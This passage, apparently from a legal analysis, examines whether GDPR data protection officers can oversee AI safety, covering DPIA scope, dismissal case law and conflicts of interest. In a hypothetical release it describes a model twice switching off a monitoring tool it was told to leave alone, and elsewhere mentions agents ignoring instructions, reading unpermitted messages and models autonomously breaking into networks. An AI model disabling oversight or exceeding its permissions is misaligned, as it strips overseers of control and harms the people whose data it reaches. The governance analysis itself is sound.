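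This brings the tumour detector's errors within the DPO's remit. A missed tumour is a physical harm to a person whose scan the tool has processed, so a DPIA that covered only legal basis and encryption would be incomplete. The DPO could properly advise testing the tool on the hospital's own scans first. The same reasoning applies to most AI tools that organisations use to assess, diagnose or rank people, so the DPO's remit includes much of what AI safety oversight of those tools would need to cover.

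### Where the remit ends

Recital 75 concerns risks that "may result from personal data processing". Article 35 has a similar limit. A high risk to anyone's rights can make a DPIA necessary, but the controller must then assess how the processing affects the protection of personal data. The glossary of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), defines a DPIA in the same terms. The minimum contents of a DPIA are narrower still, because the risks to be assessed are risks to data subjects. The victims of an AI-run attack on a power station may not be data subjects of the model's developer.

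The words "result from" would set no effective limit if they were read broadly enough to cover a model's break-ins to computer networks. A lawyer could argue for that reading on the grounds that the training text is full of names, training on it is processing personal data, and the model's skill at breaking into networks comes from that training. The same argument would cover almost everything else the model does, including writing poetry.

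A more workable test is whether the danger would remain if the system had no personal data. A recruitment tool without applicants' data could not reject anyone unfairly, but a model trained on web text with every name and address removed could still learn how attackers exploit a software flaw. The GDPR contains no such test, and applying it can be difficult. Nobody can remove all personal data from a web-sized collection of text, and some harmful skills, such as imitating a particular manager's emails, depend on personal data. The test still gives a clear answer in most cases.

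The measures that regulators recommend for protecting personal data can also leave other AI risks unaddressed. The EDPB's scraping guidelines suggest that developers filter out certain categories of data, exclude some websites, replace real data with synthetic data and reduce the risk that a model memorises and repeats its training data. A developer could do all of this without reducing the model's ability to produce information about dangerous pathogens.

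Opinion 28/2024 does not settle how far a developer's DPIA must reach because, as Mondaq notes, the EDPB left DPIAs out of the opinion's scope. Article 35(7) lists only the minimum contents of a DPIA, so a developer may choose to add a chapter on cyberattacks. But the DPO's advice on that chapter would not clearly be one of the tasks that the GDPR protects.

The remit could also shrink. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS raised concerns that the GDPR half of the Digital Omnibus would narrow the scope of data protection, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. If the Commission's narrower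 definition of personal data were adopted despite the member states' objections, fewer AI projects would reach the DPO, but the treatment of pathogen and cyberattack risks would not change.

### Seven risks

In the table below, "must" means that Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the DPO. "May" means that the organisation can choose, but the risk is often related closely enough to personal data that telling the DPO is sensible. "Need not" means that the risk is not necessarily connected with personal data, though the organisation can still mention it to the DPO.

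| Risk | Where personal data comes in | Does the DPO have to know? |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats memorised personal data | Always | Must |
| The model makes false statements about real people | Always | Must |
| Discrimination | Whenever the system assesses individuals | Must; may, if the bias concerns only groups |
| Unreliable industrial control | Only if the system uses data on workers | Need not |
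| Help with cyberattacks | Not in the skill itself, though some attacks use personal data | Need not |
| Help with biological weapons | Not in the skill itself | Need not |
| The model acts against its developer's intentions | Depends on what the model can reach | May; must, if it can reach personal data |

A DPO's concerns are closest to a model tester's when they involve memorised data. To find out whether a chatbot will reveal someone's home address, testers have to attack it with prompts designed to extract the address. Engineers look for dangerous capabilities in much the same way, so a DPO who has learned to interpret the results of extraction tests is slightly better prepared to interpret other tests.

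False statements about people come under the GDPR's accuracy principle. The EDPB recommends that developers scrape reliable sources, timestamp the data and validate it before training. Even then, a model can merge accurate facts about two people with the same surname into a false accusation, so a DPO also needs to see tests of the output. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine in answer to a general question may do far more harm than one that gets a date of birth wrong, but the dosing error falls outside the accuracy principle because it concerns no identifiable person.

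Discrimination by an AI system falls within the DPO's remit only when the system judges individuals. A recruitment tool that gives older applicants lower scores processes data about each of them, so the DPO must be involved. An image generator that draws every surgeon as a man may reinforce a prejudice without processing anybody's data. The developer may want the DPO's opinion but does not have to ask for it.

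A harm falls within the DPO's remit only if it results from processing personal data, however serious the harm is. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant adjusts valves according to temperature and pressure readings, and a mistake could kill the people on shift. The readings concern reactors and pipes, so the DPO need not be told about the system. A missed tumour and a plant explosion are both physical harms, but only the first results from processing the victim's data. If the plant added cameras that recognise who is standing near a reactor, the DPO would have to be involved with the cameras but would still not need to be involved with the valve system.

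The risk that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons falls within the DPO's remit indirectly, through the safeguards against it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Flagging users involves processing data about them, so the company's DPO must be involved. The DPO will rightly question how long the company keeps flagged conversations and how it treats people flagged by mistake. The company also has to explain what misuse it fears to show that the monitoring is necessary, so the DPO may read about the danger, but only as a reason for the monitoring. The GDPR does not require the DPO to check whether the company has measured that danger properly.

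The least predictable case is a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Developers test for this, and the same OpenAI document reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The tests themselves can also go wrong. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

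If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) ignores its instructions in a sealed test environment, the incident may not involve personal data. If it ignores the same instructions while connected to someone's inbox, it may read messages it had no permission to open, and the company may have a personal data breach. A DPO who hears only about the inbox incident therefore learns of the fault after the tests in which the company could have caught it.

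### A hypothetical release

A hypothetical company is about to release a general-purpose model, both as a chatbot and as an agent that can read users' email. The company trained the model on scraped web text and on conversations with users who had not opted out. In 10,000 attempts to extract personal data, testers obtained a private individual's real phone number 12 times, and an output filter reduced that to one. The model broke into a simulated company network in nine runs out of ten. With its safeguards off, it corrected mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen. Twice during a long programming task, it switched off a monitoring tool that it had been told to leave alone.

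The company needs a DPIA, because it processes personal data on a huge scale with new technology. A competent one would divide the facts like this:

| In the DPIA | Not in the DPIA |
|---|---|
| Where the scraped text came from and which personal details the company filtered out | Whether the text included methods for growing pathogens or attacking networks |
| The 12 phone numbers, the filter and the one that still got through | The nine successful break-ins |
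| The legal basis for training on users' conversations and how users can object | The corrected laboratory procedure |
| What the agent can read in an inbox, including messages from people who never agreed to it | The two occasions on which the model switched off its monitor |
| Which conversations the company scans for misuse, how long it keeps them and what happens to users it flags by mistake | How often a determined attacker gets past the safeguards |

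Theft of the model's weights is harder to classify. Under Opinion 28/2024, the weights appear not to be anonymous because of the phone numbers. If so, stealing them could be a personal data breach, and the DPIA should cover how the company protects them. But in the DPIA, the company would rate the theft by the harm to people whose details a thief might extract. By that measure, the theft looks like a modest leak of contact details, even though the thief would also have a tool for breaking into networks and no safeguards to stop its use.

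A DPO could advise well on every item in the left-hand column and still leave management with a misleading picture. An executive who read only the DPIA would learn that one extraction attempt in 10,000 still succeeds and that the email agent needs clearer notices. Both problems are worth fixing, but knowing about them would not help the executive decide whether the model is safe to release. The DPO also cannot block that decision.

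### What privacy review raises in practice

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead data protection regulator for many of the large technology companies, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its supervision staff review products with companies before launch. These reviews are voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Between 2021 and 2025 the staff dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The products ranged from language models and agents to facial recognition and age checks.

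AI has become a substantial part of the DPC's work. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a Dublin conference in May that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers, and that generative AI made up 79% of that share, as Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. On those figures, generative AI accounted for about a fifth of all engagement. The DPC had 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025, 498 of them concerning multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

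Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of decisions by the DPC's supervision function. Most of what Woollacott calls "decisions" were probably recommendations, since that is how the majority of the AI reviews ended. The DPC says it also secured improvements on legal basis, data minimisation (collecting no more data than the purpose needs) and the protection of children. The observations on AI technologies in its full report cover these four subjects, as well as the right to object and automated decision-making.

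Arthur Cox reports that Etsy, an online marketplace, added a link to its help centre and a statement on how long it keeps data after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised concerns about its chatbot. Meta and LinkedIn had to improve transparency, use less data and protect under-18s when they trained generative models on EU users' data, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

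In a statement of 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected through AI agents, and that they had now committed not to. It was concerned both for the users and for the people who write to them without knowing that an agent is reading. A team of model testers might never have thought to ask for this protection.

All these issues concern personal data, which is the regulator's remit, so the counts cannot show how many of the 180 products carried other dangers or whether anyone checked for them. They do show what companies have to prepare for when they deal with the regulator, and that preparation is a large part of a DPO's job. The DPC did not single out physical harm, which the wide reading of a DPIA would include.

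Privacy review can also conflict with safety work. Some companies had told people little about AI systems that detect fraud or illegal activity, because offenders who know how such a system works may be able to evade it. According to Woollacott, the DPC acknowledged this risk but insisted that companies inform people before the processing starts, not afterwards. A developer that scans conversations for attempted cyberattacks faces the same difficulty, because its DPO has a legal duty to press for openness when the people who run the safeguards have good reasons to keep the details confidential.

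### A grave risk without personal data

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a result that falls almost entirely outside data protection review. AISI had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

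Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

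AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not reflect what the public versions will do (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. These limits are reasons for caution about how the models would fare against a real company, but they do not make the result any more relevant to data protection.

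When a developer tests whether a model can break into a simulated company, no real customer or employee records are at risk. Article 38 of the GDPR therefore does not require the developer to show the result to its DPO, and the result need not appear in a data protection impact assessment. If someone later used the model to steal real medical records, the hospital that lost them would have to handle the breach, and its own DPO would be involved. The developer would have decided whether to release the model long before then.

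The result does concern the DPOs of organisations that might come under attack. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A hospital's DPO can therefore ask whether the network that holds its patients' records would withstand an attacker using a frontier model, and the hospital has to treat this as a data protection issue. The DPO of the company that built the model has no equivalent right to see how easily it can break into networks.

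## Independence: instructions, dismissal and access to the top

A DPO who learns that a new model is dangerous may object to its release, even if the GDPR gave the DPO no right to see the test results. But Article 38(3) of the GDPR protects DPOs from punishment only for carrying out their data protection tasks. If a company punishes a DPO for warning that a model can break into networks, the DPO may therefore have no claim under the GDPR, though the DPO would have a strong claim if the warning were that the model reveals private phone numbers.

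### What Article 38(3) guarantees

The three guarantees are a ban on instructions, a ban on dismissal or penalties for performing the DPO's tasks, and a direct line to the highest management. The GDPR does not define "dismissed" or "penalised". The EDPS's December 2025 guidance for the EU's own institutions interprets almost identical provisions and helps show what the guarantees mean in practice.

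According to the EDPS, an organisation may not require its DPO to get advice approved before giving it. The DPO may also change the year's audit and training plans without permission. The ban on instructions extends to indirect pressure. For example, a DPO who is on a fixed-term contract or is an outside contractor may soften an opinion for fear that the organisation will not renew the contract.

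Penalties include a delayed promotion or the loss of a benefit that colleagues receive, and threatening a penalty also counts. If a DPO advises carrying out a DPIA and management disagrees, management can overrule the DPO but cannot dismiss them for giving the advice. The organisation can still dismiss a DPO for serious misconduct at any time.

Direct reporting means that the DPO reports to senior management on data protection matters without an intermediary. If management is about to reject the DPO's advice, the DPO should be able to put the objection to whoever takes the final decision. In the EU institutions, the DPO may also go to the EDPS without telling the employer. But someone below senior management may still write the DPO's annual appraisal. The EDPS wants top management to contribute to the assessment of DPO duties, and wants it kept separate from the assessment of any other work.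 It warns of tension when a part-time DPO's appraisal is mainly about the other job. A DPO with AI duties could easily end up in that position, with a product director assessing the AI half of the work.

An organisation can also keep its DPO but leave them out of some matters, as one company fined by Luxembourg's CNPD did. A DPO who is left out has no dismissal to challenge in court, so their protection depends on a regulator discovering the exclusion and enforcing the separate duty to involve them.

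### Three rulings on dismissal

In January 2018 the German company Leistritz hired LH as head of legal affairs, and on 1 February she also became its DPO. In July the company gave her notice because it was outsourcing its legal advice and data protection work. German law allowed the company to dismiss her only for just cause, and the lower courts held that a reorganisation was not just cause. The Federal Labour Court then asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR allows national law to protect DPOs so strongly.

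The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Leistritz* (2022) that a member state may require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer (DPO), even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the DPO's tasks, provided the rule does not undermine the aims of the GDPR. The GDPR's own protection, in Article 38(3), covers any decision that ends the DPO's duties, puts the DPO at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, but only if the decision relates to the performance of the DPO's tasks. It is not meant to govern the whole employment relationship. The protection of LH, the DPO in the case, therefore came from German law. Under the GDPR alone, a genuine reorganisation would probably have been a sufficient reason to dismiss her.

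Under the draft German bill, DPOs whose appointment EU law does not require would lose the protection that LH relied on. External DPOs never had that protection, as L&E Global (2023) notes, although Article 38(3) itself applies to contractors as well as employees.

The second case, *KISA* (C-560/21), concerned removal from the DPO's post rather than the end of an employment contract. Mondaq's *ECJ strengthens position of data protection officers* describes the dispute, in which KISA, a public body in Saxony, had removed its DPO over an alleged conflict of interests. In February 2023 the Court again accepted the German requirement of just cause, according to Inside Privacy's *Court of Justice of the EU clarifies rules on data protection officers*. But it repeated that national law may not keep a DPO in post who lacks the necessary professional qualities or does not perform the tasks as the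 GDPR requires. The EDPS concludes that a rule protecting a DPO whose conflict of interests prevents independent work would also go too far.

A DPO who accepts AI duties may therefore give the employer a reason to remove them later, if the new duties conflict with the old ones. The EDPS tells EU institutions to try every other remedy first, and the obvious one would be to take the conflicting duties away. No such guidance is addressed to private employers, though a national court might expect the same of them.

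The most recent ruling came from the EFTA Court, which interprets the rules of the European Economic Area for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Rainer Silbernagl worked half-time as DPO of the University of Liechtenstein under a contract of October 2019, according to the university's *Written Observations* (2025). *E-5/25*, a summary by the Dutch government's EU law centre, ECER, explains that Silbernagl was also a postdoctoral researcher and that the dispute arose from the view that the two roles were incompatible. The university ended the employment without claiming just cause.

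The Liechtenstein courts disagreed about whether Silbernagl's employer needed just cause for the dismissal. According to the European Commission's *Written Observations* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with Silbernagl in May 2024, but the Constitutional Court set the judgment aside four months later. The Constitutional Court considered that national law required just cause for removing someone as DPO, but not for ending their employment for reasons unconnected with that function. The Supreme Court then asked the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion.

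The EFTA Court ruled on 16 December 2025 that national law may allow an employer to dismiss a DPO without just cause, as long as the dismissal is not for performing the DPO's tasks, according to UODO's *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026), a statement from Poland's data protection authority. National law may also require just cause, within the limits set in *Leistritz*. The EDPS cites the judgment as showing that "dismissal" includes ending the employment contract but is not limited to it. An employer therefore cannot avoid Article 38(3) by ending the whole job instead of the DPO role. It can end both for a reason unrelated to the DPO's tasks if national law does not require just cause.

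Much depends on who has to prove the reason for a dismissal. In a Brussels case, the Labour Court ruled against an employer that had not proved the dismissal was unconnected to the DPO role, according to Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*. Neither the GDPR nor Belgian law fixes compensation for such a dismissal, so the court awarded the three months' salary that the officer had asked for. A German court would treat a dismissal without just cause as void. Three months' salary would hardly deter a company that expected the officer's objections to delay a profitable product.

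### Stronger rules in the EU institutions

Regulation 2018/1725, the EU institutions' equivalent of the GDPR, gives their DPOs two extra protections. The first is a term of three to five years, with the possibility of reappointment. The EDPS recommends five, because a longer term makes independence easier, and requires a temporary employment contract to last at least as long as the term.

An institution may dismiss its DPO before the end of the term only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the role, and only with the EDPS's prior consent. The EDPS rules out reorganisation, abolition of the post and managerial preference as reasons. It will not object if an employer ends a DPO's contract for neglecting professional duties outside the role, provided the dismissal does not undermine the DPO's independence.

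| | GDPR alone | German law, compulsory in-house DPOs | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum term | None | None | Three years |
| Is reorganisation a valid reason to dismiss? | Probably, if genuine | No, according to the lower courts in *Leistritz* | No |
| Does a regulator have to consent? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens to an unlawful dismissal? | Depends on national law | It is void | The EDPS can order the institution to annul it |

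In 2025 the EDPS found that two institutions had ignored the consent requirement. One was the Committee of the Regions, an assembly of local and regional representatives. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the committee had dismissed its DPO without prior consent and received a reprimand. In Decision 35/2025, dated 24 July, the EDPS (2025) gave it three months to report what it had done in response.

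The second was the European Defence Agency, whose case is described in *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025). The agency's chief executive asked the EDPS for consent to dismiss the DPO. The EDPS replied that it needed more information and set a deadline. The agency missed the deadline, dismissed the DPO anyway and appointed a successor for four years. The EDPS learned of the dismissal from the DPO. When it asked the agency for confirmation, the agency admitted the same day that it had not obtained consent, and apologised.

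The agency argued that it had no experience of the procedure, that it had not meant to undermine the EDPS, and that the EDPS had never warned it against appointing a successor. The EDPS gave it credit for requesting consent and apologising, but counted the new appointment against it and issued a reprimand on 24 November 2025. The EDPS did not order the agency to reinstate the officer. It also did not decide whether the agency had good grounds to dismiss him, which it was examining in a separate file. The case therefore proves that an institution bypassed the safeguard, but not that it punished a DPO for unwelcome advice.

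The consent requirement has some use despite the two breaches, because institutions may have dropped other dismissals rather than justify them, though nobody can count those cases. But the Defence Agency's reprimand came after another person already had the job.

The agency had asked for practical guidelines, and in January 2026 the EDPS adopted binding rules on the procedure, which it announced the following month (EDPS, 2026). PPC Land's *EU watchdog tightens grip on data privacy officers with dismissal veto power* (2026) reports that an institution seeking to dismiss its DPO must now explain its reasons, supply documents such as appraisals and internal correspondence, and undertake not to dismiss the DPO or reduce the DPO's access and resources while the EDPS decides. The EDPS must let the DPO respond before it decides. It normally has six weeks and can extend this twice, by up to eight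 weeks each time, so a complicated case could take 22 weeks.

If an institution dismisses its DPO without the EDPS's consent, the EDPS must now order it to annul the dismissal and submit a proper request. If the institution ignores the order, it risks fines of up to €25,000 per infringement and €250,000 a year. These rules address the main weakness of the Defence Agency decision, at least on paper.

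### Would the protection cover AI work?

The GDPR already fully protects some of a DPO's work on AI. For example, a hospital's DPO who advises on how the tumour tool uses patients' scans is performing a task under Article 39. It is uncertain whether the same protection covers duties that the GDPR does not mention.

Suppose the hypothetical company that is about to release a chatbot and an email agent has put its DPO in charge of AI safety. In a memo to the chief executive, the DPO objects that the agent will read messages from people who never agreed to it. In a second memo the same week, the DPO opposes the release because the model broke into a simulated network in nine runs out of ten. The company then dismisses the DPO. It has broken Article 38(3) if the first memo was the reason. If the second was, the DPO would have to persuade a court that judging a model's hacking ability is one of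 a DPO's tasks.

There is a reasonable argument that a DPO's legal protection can extend to AI safety work. Article 39 lists the tasks that a DPO must have "at least", so an organisation may add others. Article 38(3) protects the DPO in performing "his or her tasks", and a court could read that phrase to include the added tasks.

The argument against extending this protection to AI duties is stronger. Article 38(6) deals separately with "other tasks and duties", which suggests that an officer's other work is separate from the DPO's tasks. In *Leistritz*, the Court of Justice of the EU linked the protection to the effectiveness of the GDPR, and break-ins to an artificial network have little to do with that. The EDPS also limits the DPO's autonomy to the tasks defined in law. None of the three rulings concerned AI duties, so the question is open, but an officer would be unwise to rely on being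 protected.

A company could extend the protection a little by changing its own policies. A DPO's tasks under Article 39 include monitoring compliance with the organisation's policies on protecting personal data. If one of those policies barred AI agents from opening customer records until they had passed tests of whether they stay within their permissions, a DPO who insisted on the tests would be doing protected work. A data protection policy could not plausibly cover a model's knowledge of pathogens, because that is not a personal data issue.

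Article 87 of the AI Act may fill part of the gap, because it extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But an officer who advises against releasing a lawful model because it is too dangerous is not necessarily reporting a breach of any law.

### Can anyone separate the two kinds of advice?

An employer may find it hard to prove which advice led to a dismissal. A hospital DPO's warning that the tumour tool misses too many tumours belongs in the DPIA, but it is also an AI safety warning. Because it is a single warning, the hospital could not plausibly claim to have punished the officer only for its safety content. If other courts follow the Brussels Labour Court and make the employer prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the DPO role, doubt about the motive will favour the officer.

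The DPO's protection against dismissal suits AI oversight in most organisations that use AI to assess people, because their AI risks and data protection risks overlap so much. It is poorly suited to a frontier developer, where a report on a cyberattack test against an artificial network can be a separate document with no personal data in it. If the company dismissed its DPO after a dispute over such a report, it would have a fair chance of showing that the dispute had nothing to do with data protection.

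Mixing the roles can also harm the officer. Suppose a hospital is annoyed by its DPO's advice on data sharing. It cannot dismiss the DPO for that advice, but if the DPO also reviews AI tools, the hospital can complain that the reviews are late or too cautious, or that the DPO misread a clinical study. Some of these complaints may be true, since the DPO is new to the subject. Even the EDPS, which can withhold consent to a dismissal, accepts failure in other professional duties as a possible ground. AI duties therefore give an employer more reasons it can lawfully use against a DPO, which weakens the protection for data protection work too.

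The other two guarantees would carry over unevenly. On work outside Article 39, a manager could probably tell the DPO which tests to consider, how many days to spend on them and which conclusions to leave out. In a joint report on the email agent, the manager could demand changes to the chapter on break-ins but not to the one on privacy, even though the board is supposed to rely on the report.

Direct access to the top carries over better to AI safety oversight. A DPO who already briefs the board on data can also mention the break-ins, and the directors can ask questions. But the 2023 survey found that DPOs most commonly report only once or twice a year, and a developer may release several models between reports.

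### What a new AI role could copy

A company that wants an independent AI overseer could copy most of these guarantees by contract. The contract could forbid anyone from dictating the overseer's findings, guarantee the overseer a hearing with the board before each release decision, and set a fixed term. It could limit dismissal to just cause and require the company to prove that cause. Independent directors, rather than the chief executive, could appraise the overseer and approve any dismissal.

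These promises are better placed in the overseer's contract than in an internal policy, because the company can rewrite a policy alone but needs the overseer's agreement to change the contract. An overseer hoping for another term may agree too readily. One remedy is a single long, non-renewable term. According to the EDPS, EU law sets a milder limit for the DPOs of Eurojust and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, who may serve no more than eight years in total.

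Even with these clauses, usually only the overseer can enforce the contract, and the overseer may prefer to take a payment and leave quietly. The company would then have paid to avoid a safeguard meant to protect other people. The EDPS's consent works differently, because an institution needs it whether or not the DPO contests the dismissal. Independent directors could play a similar role inside a company, but they answer to its shareholders and cannot impose a fine.

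Only legislation could give a public authority that power, make the guarantees apply to every company in a category, and let an overseer take confidential findings to a regulator without fear of being sued. The legislator would also have to find an authority that can tell whether an AI overseer did the job badly or was merely inconvenient. The EDPS can judge this for DPOs because data protection is its field.

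In *Leistritz*, the Court of Justice of the EU placed general protection against dismissal in the field of social policy, where the EU sets minimum requirements through directives and member states may go further. A ban on punishing AI overseers for their findings could probably go into an EU regulation on AI, as the similar ban for DPOs went into the GDPR. A general requirement of just cause would more likely have to come from a directive or from national parliaments. Many countries may still need to strengthen protection even for DPOs. In January 2026, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, Poland's data protection authority, UODO, called for specific protection against dismissal in national law because the GDPR's wording raises "great doubts of interpretation".

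## Conflicts of interest when the officer takes on AI duties

Article 38(6) of the GDPR allows a DPO to hold other duties, but the organisation must ensure that they do not create a conflict of interests. The protections against dismissal are of little use to a DPO who has such a conflict. In 2023 a German employee lost a long legal fight to remain his company's DPO because he also chaired its works council. The EU's highest court ruled in his case that a conflict exists if a DPO's other duties include deciding why or how the organisation processes personal data.

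Under that test, a DPO can keep a list of AI systems or advise on them, but generally cannot approve AI tools or lead their adoption. The test covers only decisions about personal data, so it does not stop an officer from deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be and then auditing that decision.

### The works council chair at X-FAB

The man known in the case as FC had worked for X-FAB Dresden since 1993 and chaired its works council, the body that represents employees in a German firm. In June 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him DPO so that the whole group would follow one standard. In 2017 the data protection regulator of the state of Thuringia told the parent company that a works council chair was unsuitable for the post, that the company had therefore had no DPO since 2015, and that it risked a fine of up to €50,000. In December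 the companies removed FC with immediate effect, and he sued.

Two German courts sided with FC. The Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) when a DPO's other duties create a conflict of interest. The CJEU answered in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). It found no fundamental incompatibility between the DPO's post and other work in the same organisation, but held that a DPO may not take on duties that "could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO". In particular, a DPO may not determine the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review these independently. National courts must decide each case on its facts, including the organisation's structure and internal policies.

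The GDPR's terms for objectives and methods are "purposes" and "means". The purpose of processing a chest scan might be to find tumours. The means include which scans the hospital uses, which software reads them and how long the vendor keeps them.

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied the test in June 2023 in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter*. A works council decides by resolution what employee data it needs from the employer and how to use it. The chair takes part in those decisions and represents the council externally. The court concluded that FC could not be both chair and DPO, and that X-FAB had been entitled to remove him as DPO. It left open whether an ordinary member of a works council could be a DPO.

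The German judges also explained that DPOs do not have a conflict of interest merely because they review the results of their own advice, since every DPO has to both advise and monitor. As a rule, the conflict begins when the other job lets the officer shape data processing. A hospital's DPO may therefore check whether the trial of the tumour tool was adequate if they advised testing it on the hospital's own scans, but not if they selected the tool.

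### Posts that regulators consider incompatible

In its guidelines on DPOs, WP29, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB, listed posts that may conflict with the role. As a rule of thumb, these include the chief executive, the chief operating, financial and medical officers, and the heads of marketing, human resources and IT. More junior jobs can also conflict if the holder determines the purposes and means of data processing. An external DPO may have a conflict if the client asks them to represent it in court in a data protection case.

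The list includes chief medical officers, so the medical director who decides whether the tumour tool's error rate is tolerable could not also be the hospital's DPO.

The EDPS guidance for the EU institutions adds to the roles that can conflict with a DPO's duties. It includes middle managers with operational control over data processing, for example in compliance or the medical service. It also gives the example of a part-time DPO from the IT service who has to assess processing they designed. A conflict can arise later too, when a DPO has to review processing they ran in an earlier post. Other duties must leave the DPO enough time for their own tasks.

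The mention of compliance matters because a compliance department is an obvious place to put AI governance. A compliance officer who designs the checks on an AI hiring tool, and decides which applicants' files to sample, has designed data processing that the DPO must review. Private firms need not follow guidance addressed to EU institutions, but national regulators have taken a similar view.

Many organisations have ignored the list. *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* (Partene, 2025) notes that in the 2023 European survey, more than 20% of respondents in seven countries said their DPO belonged to the highest management.

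### Belgium's two decisions on risk managers

AKD's *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines Proximus for DPO's conflicting functions* (2020) reports that the DPO of Proximus, a large telecoms provider, was also its head of compliance, risk management and internal audit. Many firms would have considered this combination safe, but it led to the first widely noticed fine for a DPO's conflicting roles. Proximus argued that all three departments only advised and that the DPO took no decisions about processing in any of them.

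The Belgian authority, the APD, rejected this defence in its *Décision quant au fond 18/2020* (2020). Its inspectors had argued that conflicts are not limited to people who determine the purposes and means of processing, and that the DPO had considerable operational responsibility for data processing in the three departments. At the hearing, the authority said that internal auditors may report facts that lead to an employee's dismissal, whereas employees must be able to confide in a DPO.

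The authority concluded that nobody independent was overseeing data processing in the three departments, according to Hunton's *Belgian DPA Sanctions Company for Non-Compliance with the GDPR's DPO Requirements*. It fined the company €50,000 and gave it three months to resolve the conflict.

The following year the APD dealt with a bank whose DPO headed three units: operational risk, information risk and special investigations. The bank argued that these units belonged to the second line of defence and did not start any processing of their own. In *Décision quant au fond 141/2021* (2021), the APD replied that supervisors need information about what they supervise. The bank's register listed many categories of personal data that the three units used. The units determined the purposes and means of processing when they decided which data the first line had to hand over and what to do with them.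 The bank answered that its supervisors only read the data, but reading personal data counts as processing under the GDPR.

The fine was €75,000, according to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 994*. The breach lasted until July 2021, when a full-time DPO started work at the bank.

This reasoning counts against having the DPO run AI oversight, because much of that oversight consists of reading records about people. Suppose the hypothetical company about to release a chatbot puts its DPO in charge of the unit that looks for misuse. The unit has to decide which conversations to scan, which user details to attach and when to delete the file. Under the Belgian approach, the DPO would then determine the means of processing personal data for millions of users. The argument that AI safety oversight is second-line work, and so suitable for a DPO, fails once the DPO heads the unit that does it.

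Lexgo's *Insufficient cybersecurity measures under GDPR* describes a later decision in which the authority accepted that a financial institution's DPO was also its chief information security officer. The security officer presented risks to management, and management decided what to do about them. The authority seems to have treated this case differently from the bank and Proximus because this officer only gave advice, whereas the other two ran departments that used personal data. The same distinction would allow a DPO to advise on AI but not to head an AI risk department.

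### Fines elsewhere

Berlin's regulator imposed a much larger fine, of €525,000, in September 2022. According to the BlnBDI's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022), a subsidiary of an e-commerce group had a DPO who was also managing director of two service companies in the group. Those companies handled customer service and orders for the subsidiary, so the DPO was supervising data processing that he managed himself. The regulator warned the subsidiary in 2021 and fined it after finding a year later that nothing had changed. In setting the amount, the regulator took into account the group's turnover of hundreds of millions of euros and the subsidiary's decision to keep the officer in post for almost a year after the warning. The fine was not yet final when the regulator announced it.

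A DPO who works for an outside firm could face a similar conflict with AI. If the firm also runs the client's AI monitoring software, it processes data on the client's behalf, and its employee would have to supervise that processing as the client's DPO. Partene reports that the EDPB considers such an arrangement non-compliant.

Mondaq's *Conflict of Interest and the Data Protection Officer Under the GDPR* collects cases from 2024 and 2025:

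| Case | The DPO's other position | Fine |
|---|---|---|
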